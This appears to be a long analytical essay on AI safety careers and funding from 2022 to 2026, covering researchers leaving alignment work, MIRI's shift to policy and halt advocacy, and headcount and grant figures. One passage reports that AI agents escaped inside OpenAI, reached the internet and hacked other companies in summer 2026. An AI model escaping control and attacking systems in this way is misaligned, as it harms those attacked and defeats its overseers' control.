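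Closing the offices probably did not shrink the field. One commenter's understanding was that the organisations using them had raised money from the same funders for a new office within weeks. FAR later opened FAR Labs in Berkeley, which the physicist Steve Hsu said on the podcast Manifold could hold 120 AI safety researchers.

### From alignment to human intelligence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen left alignment research because he thought people were not capable of it. His profile on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, describes him as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement". According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he decided after seven years at MIRI that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and he does not think anybody else is either.

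He set out his reasons in a 2025 request for donations on Manifund, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*. He considers alignment "likely far too difficult for the current generation of humans", so he thinks the only hope is to delay AGI until people can solve it. He wants to speed up germline engineering, which changes the DNA that children inherit, so that a later generation includes many more people capable of major scientific insights. He had studied the subject for about three years by then, so his interest began around 2022.

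Some of these brilliant people might build AGI, which Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), accepts as a valid concern in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He answers it first with a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so a higher level is probably safer.

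His second argument is that people trying to build AGI can fail many times and learn from each failure, while people trying to make it safe may get only one attempt. Safety researchers must therefore rely more on theory and foresight, so extra intelligence should help them more. He also expects cleverer AI researchers to understand the danger sooner, and to find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly more able than they are.

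Rafe Kennedy, who gave the project $7,000, was less sure about that last point. Kennedy thought John von Neumann was probably more intelligent than the founders of the AI-risk field, yet might well have worked on making AI more capable. If parents and scientists only want children slightly cleverer than anyone who has lived so far, those children may not notice the danger unprompted. Kennedy also had ethical doubts about choosing the traits of unborn children, but guessed that the plan would halve the risk if it worked and there was enough time.

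The harder problem is time. A critic of a similar proposal, *New cause area*, pointed out that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for at least 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks the technology is unlikely to take longer than 5 to 20 years to become feasible. Together, these periods put the first enhanced researchers somewhere between 2050 and 2070. The plan can therefore work only if AGI arrives very late, either because it proves hard to build or because governments hold it back. Benson-Tilsen sees a substantial chance that AGI will arrive too soon, but also a substantial chance that it won't, and argues that the possible benefit is large enough to justify the work. Kennedy saw the project as preparation for a long pause in AI development, and was glad that other people were trying to bring one about.

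Benson-Tilsen partly credits Yudkowsky for the idea, and Habryka's October list had named intelligence enhancement among humanity's best chances. Benson-Tilsen lived on his savings at first, but by around the start of 2026 his Manifund account showed about $106,500 in donations, $75,000 of it from one gift. *SFF's HSEE grant round* invited applications for work on human intelligence. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, offered to introduce researchers to funders. Over 100 people attended Benson-Tilsen's conference in June 2025, but they included scientists, entrepreneurs and parents, so attendance does not show how many others had left alignment.

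### Departures that leave little trace

Benson-Tilsen left his research field but still works to reduce the danger from AI. The first-hand accounts above include nobody who left more completely, by going into unrelated work or starting a company that sells AI products. That is weak evidence about how many people did, because those who leave a field have little reason to explain their decision to those who stayed.

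Reports of exhaustion are easier to find than reports of people leaving because of it. One regular user of the Lightcone offices wrote that deciding whom to admit had led to unpleasant competition for status, which "burned out the lightcone team pretty hard". The team kept working, as did Yudkowsky and Demski after they described their own burnout. The pseudonymous Prometheus was discouraged for a different reason. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus described how AI safety became mainstream in 2023 and talented people poured in, and felt that changing career a year earlier would have made everything far easier. Prometheus had already left cryptocurrency because it was too crowded, but did not report leaving alignment.

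The people who do write about leaving are unusual. Benson-Tilsen was raising money for a new project and needed to explain why it mattered. Habryka and Pace had to tell more than 100 people why they were losing their desks. A junior researcher whose grant ran out has nobody waiting for an explanation and may want to return one day. Habryka commented that money had become scarcer since FTX failed, which made it more important to seem reasonable and competent. That gives anyone hoping for a future grant a reason to keep their doubts private. Some people who left in 2025 and 2026 had become more optimistic, so even a complete list of departures would not measure pessimism.

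Surveys have the same weakness. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found 78% of respondents still doing alignment research, but only 46% of alumni replied, and those who had left the field had the least reason to reply. The true share of alumni still doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36%, if all the non-respondents had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed.

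## The turn to governance and public advocacy, 2023 to 2026

Benson-Tilsen's plan to raise a cleverer generation of scientists works only if somebody delays AGI for decades. In 2023 MIRI, his former employer, made delaying AGI its main aim. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, so they set out to persuade governments to stop companies from building AI more capable than people.

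### The argument for buying time

If solving alignment takes longer than building an AI that needs it, the solution will come too late. People can prevent this only by speeding up alignment research or delaying the AI. A reader of MIRI's announcement wrote that if alignment work can't go faster, work on AI capabilities has to go slower.

Estimates from MIRI's staff suggest how large the gap might be between the arrival of AGI and the time when it could be made safe. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. That autumn, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because of one reply of 52. If safety took 30 years, the gap would be 21 years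 by the median estimate and about 15 by the mean.

Yudkowsky saw little prospect of solving alignment sooner with more people and money, because he thought the field could not tell real progress from the appearance of it. That leaves delaying dangerous AI. A company that stops on its own gains little time, since its competitors carry on. Everyone able to build such a system has to stop, including people who see no danger in it, and only governments can make them. One government is not enough, because chips and engineers can move abroad. The argument therefore leads to an international agreement, and to public campaigning to make politicians want one.

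People can reject this reasoning if they expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research, so that R shrinks quickly, or if they think governments will never cooperate, so that T doesn't grow. But the case for delay does not need MIRI's near-certainty that alignment will fail, so someone who campaigns to slow AI down may be far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. One critic of MIRI's certainty, replying to its announcement, put the chance of losing most of the future's value to failed alignment at about 50%, and thought this more than enough to justify a pause.

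### From Katja Grace's essay to the TIME article

In October 2022 Habryka complained that people in the field could hardly discuss delaying AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made the case for delay publicly on 22 December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She pointed out that people who feared a dangerous machine had worked hard to build a safe one first, but had given little thought to not building it. Societies had already slowed or abandoned other tempting technologies, including human cloning and geoengineering. Grace also questioned whether countries were really in a race they had to win, since none would benefit from an AI that nobody can control. She argued that delay could take many forms, some of them modest.

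Three months later, Yudkowsky demanded much more. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. On the rough figures above, a six-month pause would close about 2% of the gap.

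He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Governments would close the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The cap would have to fall over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a developer under a fixed cap could, after three years, match a model that had once needed eight times the cap.

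In the most disputed passage, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Defenders said this was what it means to treat AI like nuclear weapons. Critics answered that treaties bind the countries that sign them, whereas Yudkowsky would also use force against countries that had not. His view follows fairly directly from his estimate that extinction is otherwise almost certain, which makes a somewhat higher risk of nuclear war worth accepting. If the chance of extinction is one in five, many people who are seriously worried about AI consider accepting that risk reckless.

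In the article he was also slightly more hopeful than in 2021, when he had seen no political way out. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard of the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI, and this gave him a "tiny flash of hope". Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reported that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing.

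### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI changed course during 2023 and announced the change in January 2024, in a post by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. Its first priority was now policy work to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of reckless hands. Its second was communications, mainly to support the policy work. MIRI would still fund some research, including technical alignment work, but expected to give it a lower priority. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

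Bourgon gave two reasons. The first was that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Some of its staff became more pessimistic after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they took as evidence that developers might reach dangerous AI with few new ideas. The second was that policymakers and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading researchers in machine learning, had spoken publicly about the risk, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That December, Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking them for their probability of doom.

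These causes arose at different times, which helps to separate their effects. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in their main research programme by December 2020, but spent the next two years looking for a better plan without turning to politics. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had thought an international agreement even less promising than alignment research, which had a poor record of progress. Pessimism therefore made MIRI willing to change, but the new public interest largely explains why it changed in 2023 and chose policy.

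In May 2024 MIRI explained how it would campaign. Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, the advisers they trust (particularly those with national security experience), and the general public. Duleba rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic and save up credibility, arguing that other organisations already worked that way and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. MIRI would leave it to others to organise protests and build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because he already had more demands on his time and energy than he could meet.

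### Lisa Thiergart's dissent and the agent-foundations team

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. Thiergart supported a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI had more to offer through research in the longer run, and wanted it to hire more people to do experiments. Regulators did not yet know how to measure whether a model was safe, and Thiergart saw answering such questions as a priority for the next year or two. Thiergart thought technical evidence aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and doubted that campaigners would win substantial regulation within one to three years.

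MIRI acted on part of this advice. In 2024 it set up a Technical Governance Team to do technical research to support policy, starting with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, a former member of the sharp left turn project. Stewart reported that MIRI hoped the team would have five to eight people by the end of the year. Its first tasks included studying the weaknesses of AI companies' own safety policies and responding to government requests for comment.

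Thiergart had also hoped that MIRI would use its experience in agent foundations to produce theory useful to regulators, but the agent-foundations team left at the end of June. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the discussions leading to this decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, a MIRI staff member thought it good that agent-foundations research existed but said that the leadership did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. Another commenter, who was helping the researchers find a host organisation, had at first thought the split a serious mistake. After talking to the team, this commenter decided that its members would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than working for leaders who doubted them. The team had not yet agreed on a leader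 or a common programme.

### The governance team, the book and the money

The Technical Governance Team mainly works on how countries could check that nobody is breaking an agreement to stop. Training a leading model takes very many specialised chips, so the team has studied whether inspectors could monitor them and whether the chips could report how they are used in a way their owners cannot falsify. The team also drafted an international agreement (MIRI, 2025). In another paper, it compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI's leaders believed this before the team existed, so the paper adds detail to their case but provides little independent confirmation of it.

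Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book argues that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. It became a New York Times bestseller and drew praise from Bengio, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon, among others. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress. Some members of Congress also told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI thought it was too early to judge the effect.

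In December 2024 MIRI did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for campaigning. It found out a year later, when it held its first fundraiser since 2019 and raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it sought. The total included $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million.

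MIRI had expected to end 2025 with about $10 million before any of these gifts. The gifts brought its reserves to roughly $26 million, enough for a little over three years at its planned 2026 budget of $8 million. That budget is slightly more than the $7.7 million it spent in 2020, when its research staff was largest. MIRI kept its income after changing its purpose, although one person gave about 60% of the new money.

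By the summer of 2026 MIRI was running a daily news service called AI StopWatch, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). The service also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that people who come for those subjects will also read the argument about extinction. MIRI had published an article in The Hill urging the United States to lead a global halt, and its governance team had six new papers due at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. It had also issued a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI, which MIRI updated in October. Another memo that autumn warned that people may soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI agent.

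### Researchers who moved into policy

Outside MIRI's leadership, Peter Barnett is the clearest case of a researcher who turned to policy because of pessimism about alignment. Around the time he moved to governance, he and Jeremy Gillen wrote a report arguing that, without fundamental advances, training powerful AI will by default end in misalignment and catastrophe. Gillen shared that forecast but stayed in theoretical research.

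Thiergart, by contrast, wanted to supply regulators with measurements and standards they lacked, a motive that someone hopeful about alignment could share. Two more researchers, Aaron Scher and Joe Collman, joined the governance team in 2024, according to MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Scher had worked independently on interpretability and sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A new job is weak evidence of motive, since an independent researcher may also want colleagues and a salary.

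Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. He was far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about alignment and more hopeful about ordinary politics. His post did not exist until the government founded the institute in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. His views and the new opening could explain the move, and he need not have despaired of technical work to make it.

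Others entered this work because public interest had created jobs in it. Stewart had taught mathematics and programming and done research at AI Impacts before joining MIRI's growing communications team. Such hires expanded advocacy without taking anyone away from alignment research, so they are weak evidence of how pessimistic researchers were.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. A researcher could believe that and still think alignment is solvable, given enough time and better incentives.

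### Lost research, lost credibility and poor odds

Some readers of MIRI's announcement thought it was giving up on research too early. One believed that foundational work might solve alignment within ten years, and counted only 10 to 20 people who had ever tried original approaches, many of whom shared the same assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, until Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest and made the ether unnecessary. The example shows that a stuck field can suddenly progress, but it gives no reason to expect progress before a particular deadline.

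Another reader said that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Someone who had also found MIRI's decision demoralising, but meant to keep working anyway, replied that people should do what they think will work rather than pretend to believe in a plan so that others will try it.

A more practical objection was that a delay helps only if people use it to make progress on alignment. One commenter on the June 2024 newsletter suggested maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment progress. By that measure, a twenty-year halt with research at a tenth of its normal speed achieves only as much as two years at full speed. A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but by December 2025 it was supporting only a small amount in-house. The objection applies more to MIRI than to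 the field, because MIRI's former theorists continued their work elsewhere and AI companies were hiring technical safety staff.

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, worried that if MIRI told the public that alignment was extremely hard, and researchers then made progress or appeared to, people might stop listening to its other warnings too. Another reader answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. In a separate comment, Wei Dai warned that a public mistake by MIRI could also discredit everyone else who wanted a pause. MIRI replied that it could rely on claims that policymakers can check more easily, such as that nobody has solved alignment and that experts disagree about how to do so.

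Critics also complained that MIRI rarely predicts anything that would happen before the disaster, so nobody can test its theory in time. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, after their book appeared. (The critic is Matthew Barnett, not Peter Barnett of MIRI.) Defenders had earlier compared MIRI's forecast to predicting the climate in 2100 without knowing next month's weather. One commenter replied that a climate forecast for 2100 also implies something about 2040 and 2070. That reply seems right, and the lack of earlier predictions is a weakness in a campaign that asks governments to act before the evidence is complete.

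MIRI has never said that an agreement is likely. Bourgon wrote that policy was very unlikely to save humanity, and that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. MIRI is right to compare the plans' chances, but its conclusion depends on its low estimate of the chance that technical research will succeed, which many of its critics dispute.

One critic expected governments to act only after a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to frighten people but not to destroy them, and doubted that advocacy would make much difference then. In *robo's Shortform* (2024), by contrast, a forum user argued that if something like a wave of job losses convinced 40% of people that AI could take over, governments might suddenly be willing to do a great deal, and almost nobody in the field had worked out what they should do. Bourgon also thought that early groundwork could prove useful after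 a disaster. If they are right, a draft treaty is most valuable after a warning shot.

In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said that the Senate had held no serious discussion of AI's threat to human existence. Something like a warning shot came that summer, when AI agents got loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies, as Yudkowsky and colleagues recount. By the autumn some heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another such warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out what he thought AI legislation should contain, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*. But Anthropic had stopped well short of MIRI's main demand, an indefinite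 halt. In June it had said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, a position much closer to MIRI's off switch.

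## What headcounts and grants show, 2022 to 2026

Only a few dozen people have publicly explained why they changed direction after 2022, while the field grew by roughly 700 full-time equivalents (FTEs) over the next three years. If their accounts are typical, staff and money should have moved from mathematical theory into experiments, company jobs and policy. The published figures broadly fit that shift, but part of the apparent change comes from different counting methods.

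### Technical and non-technical staff

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time-equivalent staff in 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put the numbers for 2025 at about 600 and 500. By these estimates, technical staff doubled and non-technical staff grew fivefold, which raised the non-technical share from 25% to 45%.

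That implies annual growth of 26% for technical work and 71% for non-technical work. When McAleese fitted curves to his 2025 data, he got lower rates of 21% and about 30%. The 30% is rough because he fitted a straight line to the non-technical data, which adds the same number of people every year and so has no constant percentage growth. Counting back from 2025, McAleese's rates imply about 340 technical and 230 non-technical FTEs in 2022, a non-technical share of 40%.

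The gap arises because the two lists cover different people. In 2022 McAleese counted researchers and removed two organisations that had no full-time researchers. In 2025 he included campaigners and a group that supports whistleblowers, and he found more organisations. His estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rose from about four people in 2022 to 25 in 2025. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25 were relevant to the governance of advanced AI.

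The 2022 technical count included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, but the 2025 table has no row for such people. Adding 80 people to the 2025 technical count would lower that year's non-technical share to 42%.

One way to avoid these differences is to use the 2025 list for both years, keeping only the groups that already existed in 2022. Those groups have 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs.

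| Basis for the 2022 figure | Non-technical share in 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A commenter's lower estimate of 55 non-technical staff | 15% | 45% |
| McAleese's rounded totals | 25% | 45% |
| 2025 totals worked back at his growth rates | 40% | 45% |
| Groups on the 2025 list that existed by 2022 | 43% | 45% |

The last row probably understates the change. McAleese uses each organisation's present headcount for every year since it was founded, so his figures show DeepMind with 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. A policy institute that doubled its staff after 2022 would add nothing to his growth figures. Non-technical work probably grew faster than technical work, but its share may have risen by anywhere from a few percentage points to twenty or more.

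Governments account for much of the non-technical growth that the list does capture. Groups founded since 2023 have 195 non-technical FTEs, 85 of them at the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. New advocacy groups, including PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI in its new role, have 46. Officials created the government posts after AI became a public issue, so this part of the growth is weak evidence of whether researchers had despaired of alignment.

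### AI companies and the missing count for 2026

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had about 55 of the 277 technical FTEs McAleese counted in 2022 and 85 of the 604 he counted in 2025. Their share fell from 20% to 14%, so his figures do not show a rush into company jobs. But he counted only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from published research. Readers thought the company figures were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's team alone at more than 40.

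A wider definition of safety work gives a much higher headcount. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that over 500 people, mostly at companies, work "in some sense" on adjusting models' behaviour through training. Their work includes descendants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Habryka and Ngo thought served products more than safety. Anyone who agrees with them would exclude most of these people from the count.

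Nobody appears to have published a full count for 2026. In March 2026, Parmy Olson guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. Arb Research put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies in 2025. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when Pollard wrote *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), so its safety teams could have just under 265 people if that limit still holds there. McAleese had counted 40 there a year earlier.

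Figures for single organisations are more reliable. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview. McAleese's table lists 31. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people.

### The share left in agent foundations

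McAleese lists three active agent-foundations groups, Dovetail Research with five FTEs, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Together they have eight of the 604 FTEs in technical work, or 1.3%. He also lists MIRI under agent foundations, with ten FTEs, and gives 2024 as the year it closed. MIRI's agent-foundations team left that year, but the institute stayed open, and McAleese lists it again as an advocacy group with five staff. That number looks too low, since MIRI had hoped to have at least five people on its governance team alone.

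On the same list, agent foundations had 17 of 386 technical FTEs in 2022, or 4.4%. MIRI's departure explains the whole fall. The list would not show any other decline, because an institute that cut its theorists from 20 to two would appear with two in every year. The count also leaves out people who continue this work alone or in small, unlisted groups.

Arb Research named eight people working on agent foundations in 2025, including Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI. It also estimated that Vanessa Kosoy's programme had three FTEs and that four other neighbouring subjects had between one and ten each: self-trust in agents that modify themselves, natural abstractions, and two lines of work on making AI accept correction, one of which includes Jeremy Gillen. Even if all four had ten, the total would be 51, or about 8% of McAleese's technical field. The true figure is lower because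 some people appear under more than one subject.

Soares thought in 2022 that only three to six people were working on agent foundations as he understood it, so the number of theorists may have changed little since then. Their share fell largely because many people joined other kinds of research, such as evaluations, where Arb Research estimated there were more than 100 full-time equivalents.

### People who switched and people who joined

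A changing share does not show that anybody changed jobs. The growth in non-technical staff has three parts:

*growth = newcomers − leavers + net switchers from technical work*

McAleese's rounded totals show growth of 400 people. The technical field had only 300 people in 2022, so even if all of them had moved into policy, at least 100 of the additional staff must have come from outside the technical field. The totals would be the same if all 400 were newcomers and no technical researchers had switched to policy.

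If the counts are comparable, at least 700 of the 1,100 people in the field in 2025, or 64%, were not in it in 2022. Judging by its own alumni figures, MATS could account for up to half of them. But some apparent newcomers are people McAleese missed in his earlier count. One reader noticed that his estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 technical researchers to over 100, and suspected that he was still undercounting by 50% to 100%. McAleese answered that he had added organisations and stopped assuming that each one grew gradually from a single person.

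Measuring switching would require a list of the people in the field in 2022 and a yearly record of what each worked on afterwards. Counting newcomers requires a work history for everyone now in the field, and counting leavers would mean tracing people who no longer publish or answer surveys. To learn how far pessimism caused the moves, researchers would need to have asked people about their views before they moved, because people may later describe their reasons to suit their new job.

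The AI Watch database listed individuals, but in 2022 a commenter found that it omitted John Wentworth, Vivek Hebbar and several other known researchers, as well as organisations such as the Alignment Research Center. The record closest to complete covers the six-person team that Soares mentored, which is too small to represent the field.

Headcounts also give a trainee and a leading researcher equal weight. Another commenter cited Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of a field's output comes from the square root of its number of contributors, or 20 people in a field of 400. If the rule holds even roughly, a dozen well-chosen career moves could matter more than hundreds of new jobs, yet they would barely change McAleese's totals.

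### Grants in 2025 and 2026

Funding has grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. That month, it committed as much every three days, on average, as the FTX Future Fund gave to AI safety in its whole existence, by McAleese's estimate.

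The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough figures for other donors. It uses a slightly different definition, so its 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is higher. It also counts some money twice, because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
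| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $16 million | $50 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion |

Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 74% to 56%, so the field depends on it somewhat less. The funder says staff time is now the main limit on its work, and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator.

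Small grants have not kept up with the large increase in the field's funding. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the Long-Term Future Fund's AI safety giving at about $3 million a year and warns of delays. The fund paid out about $12 million across all its causes in the sixteen months to April 2023. Someone who wants a year to work independently on theory may therefore find money harder to get than in 2022.

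A LessWrong post, *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding*, found $28 million in recorded technical grants from Open Philanthropy for 2024 and classed 68% of that money, about $19 million, as evaluations and benchmarks. Large grants for experiments followed. Redwood Research received $36.6 million in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving's staff later recommended more than $70 million over two years. FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

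Theory has since attracted large grants too, though mostly for work other than agent foundations. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving had worked at the UK AI Security Institute on proofs that methods such as debate would succeed given enough data and computing power. Coefficient Giving describes Resolution's subject only as "rigorous alignment research", so some of the money may pay for experiments. Another $10 million will help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant twelve days after the first conversation. Together the two grants come to at most 17% of the $1 billion expected for 2026, compared with theory's share of about 12% of the identifiable AI grants on the Future Fund's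 public list.

Governments also pay for some of this work. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. Arb Research lists the AI Security Institute and ARIA, another British public funder, among the backers of Kosoy's programme, so public money now supports a line of theory that MIRI praised in 2020. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the American and British institutes had struggled to keep staff, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

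### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Pollard reported that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, but donors have already begun to prepare. Coefficient Giving cites the expected money as one reason for expanding organisations now.

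Much of it may go to other causes. Bradley Olson reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that Anthropic would keep much of its safety research inside the company and that the fund might address AI's effects on jobs. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for charity, and that they might give away a tenth of it, or $37 billion, each year. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would roughly match the table's total for 2026. Nobody knows the real percentage, and the amount available depends on the two companies' share prices.

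The new donors could also change what the field works on. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expected them to favour evaluations, alignment research and pragmatic policy work over groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to stop the companies. But Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, gave MIRI $10 million in 2026, so links to the company do not rule out such grants. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, so it could not take the founders' money.

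Gifts of honestly earned shares carry little risk of the clawbacks that followed FTX's collapse. But organisations that hire based on expected donations would still be vulnerable if AI share prices fell. As TNW pointed out, there would then be less money for outside checks on AI companies, whether or not their models had become safer.

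## Whether the moves were justified by what was known at the time

Headcounts show where people went, but not whether they were right to go. A sensible decision can turn out badly, so the fair test is what a researcher could have known in 2022 and 2023. Nobody published a complete argument for leaving foundational research, but the reasons people gave fit together into one with four premises:

- Foundational research will not succeed in time.
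- One more person would do more good in some other kind of work.
- The researcher's skills are useful there.
- Enough other people will stay to keep foundational research going.

### Whether foundational research could succeed in time

The case against MIRI's own programme was fairly strong. Soares guessed in 2022 that, at the past decade's pace, agent foundations research would need about a century to yield enough understanding. In MIRI's poll the following autumn, most of its researchers expected AGI within ten years. Even at five times the old pace, the research would take about twenty years, at least a decade longer than most of them expected to have.

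But according to a footnote in MIRI's January 2024 announcement, its leaders Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to become smarter. This view gives no reason to leave theory for experiments, because experiments on alignment are technical work too. Such a move requires a reason to think that theory in particular is too slow.

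The evidence for that was thinner. One reader of the announcement counted only 10 to 20 people who had tried original approaches, many with similar assumptions. Their failures prove less if their attempts were alike. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the problem is within reach, and that if it is, each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success. After 15 independent failures, the chance that it is within reach falls to 17%. If the 15 people thought so alike that their work amounted to only three independent attempts, it falls only to 42%.

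Another doubt is whether a finished theory would apply to real AI systems. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, one participant argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a messy subject is hard to tell apart from one that nobody yet understands. Another participant, who had found the main result behind a paper on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, called agent foundations an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy but saw little connection between it and the AI now in development. The discussion took place in 2026, but people could have made all these arguments in 2022.

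Language models had also begun to provide evidence. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* contends that GPT-4 undercut this prediction, because it already had a good grasp of what people value. Soares's answer was that he expected language models to do well on moral questions whether or not his larger argument was right, since a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. If GPT-4 does count as good news, it makes alignment on existing models look easier, and researchers would then have a reason to leave theory for experiments out of optimism rather than pessimism.

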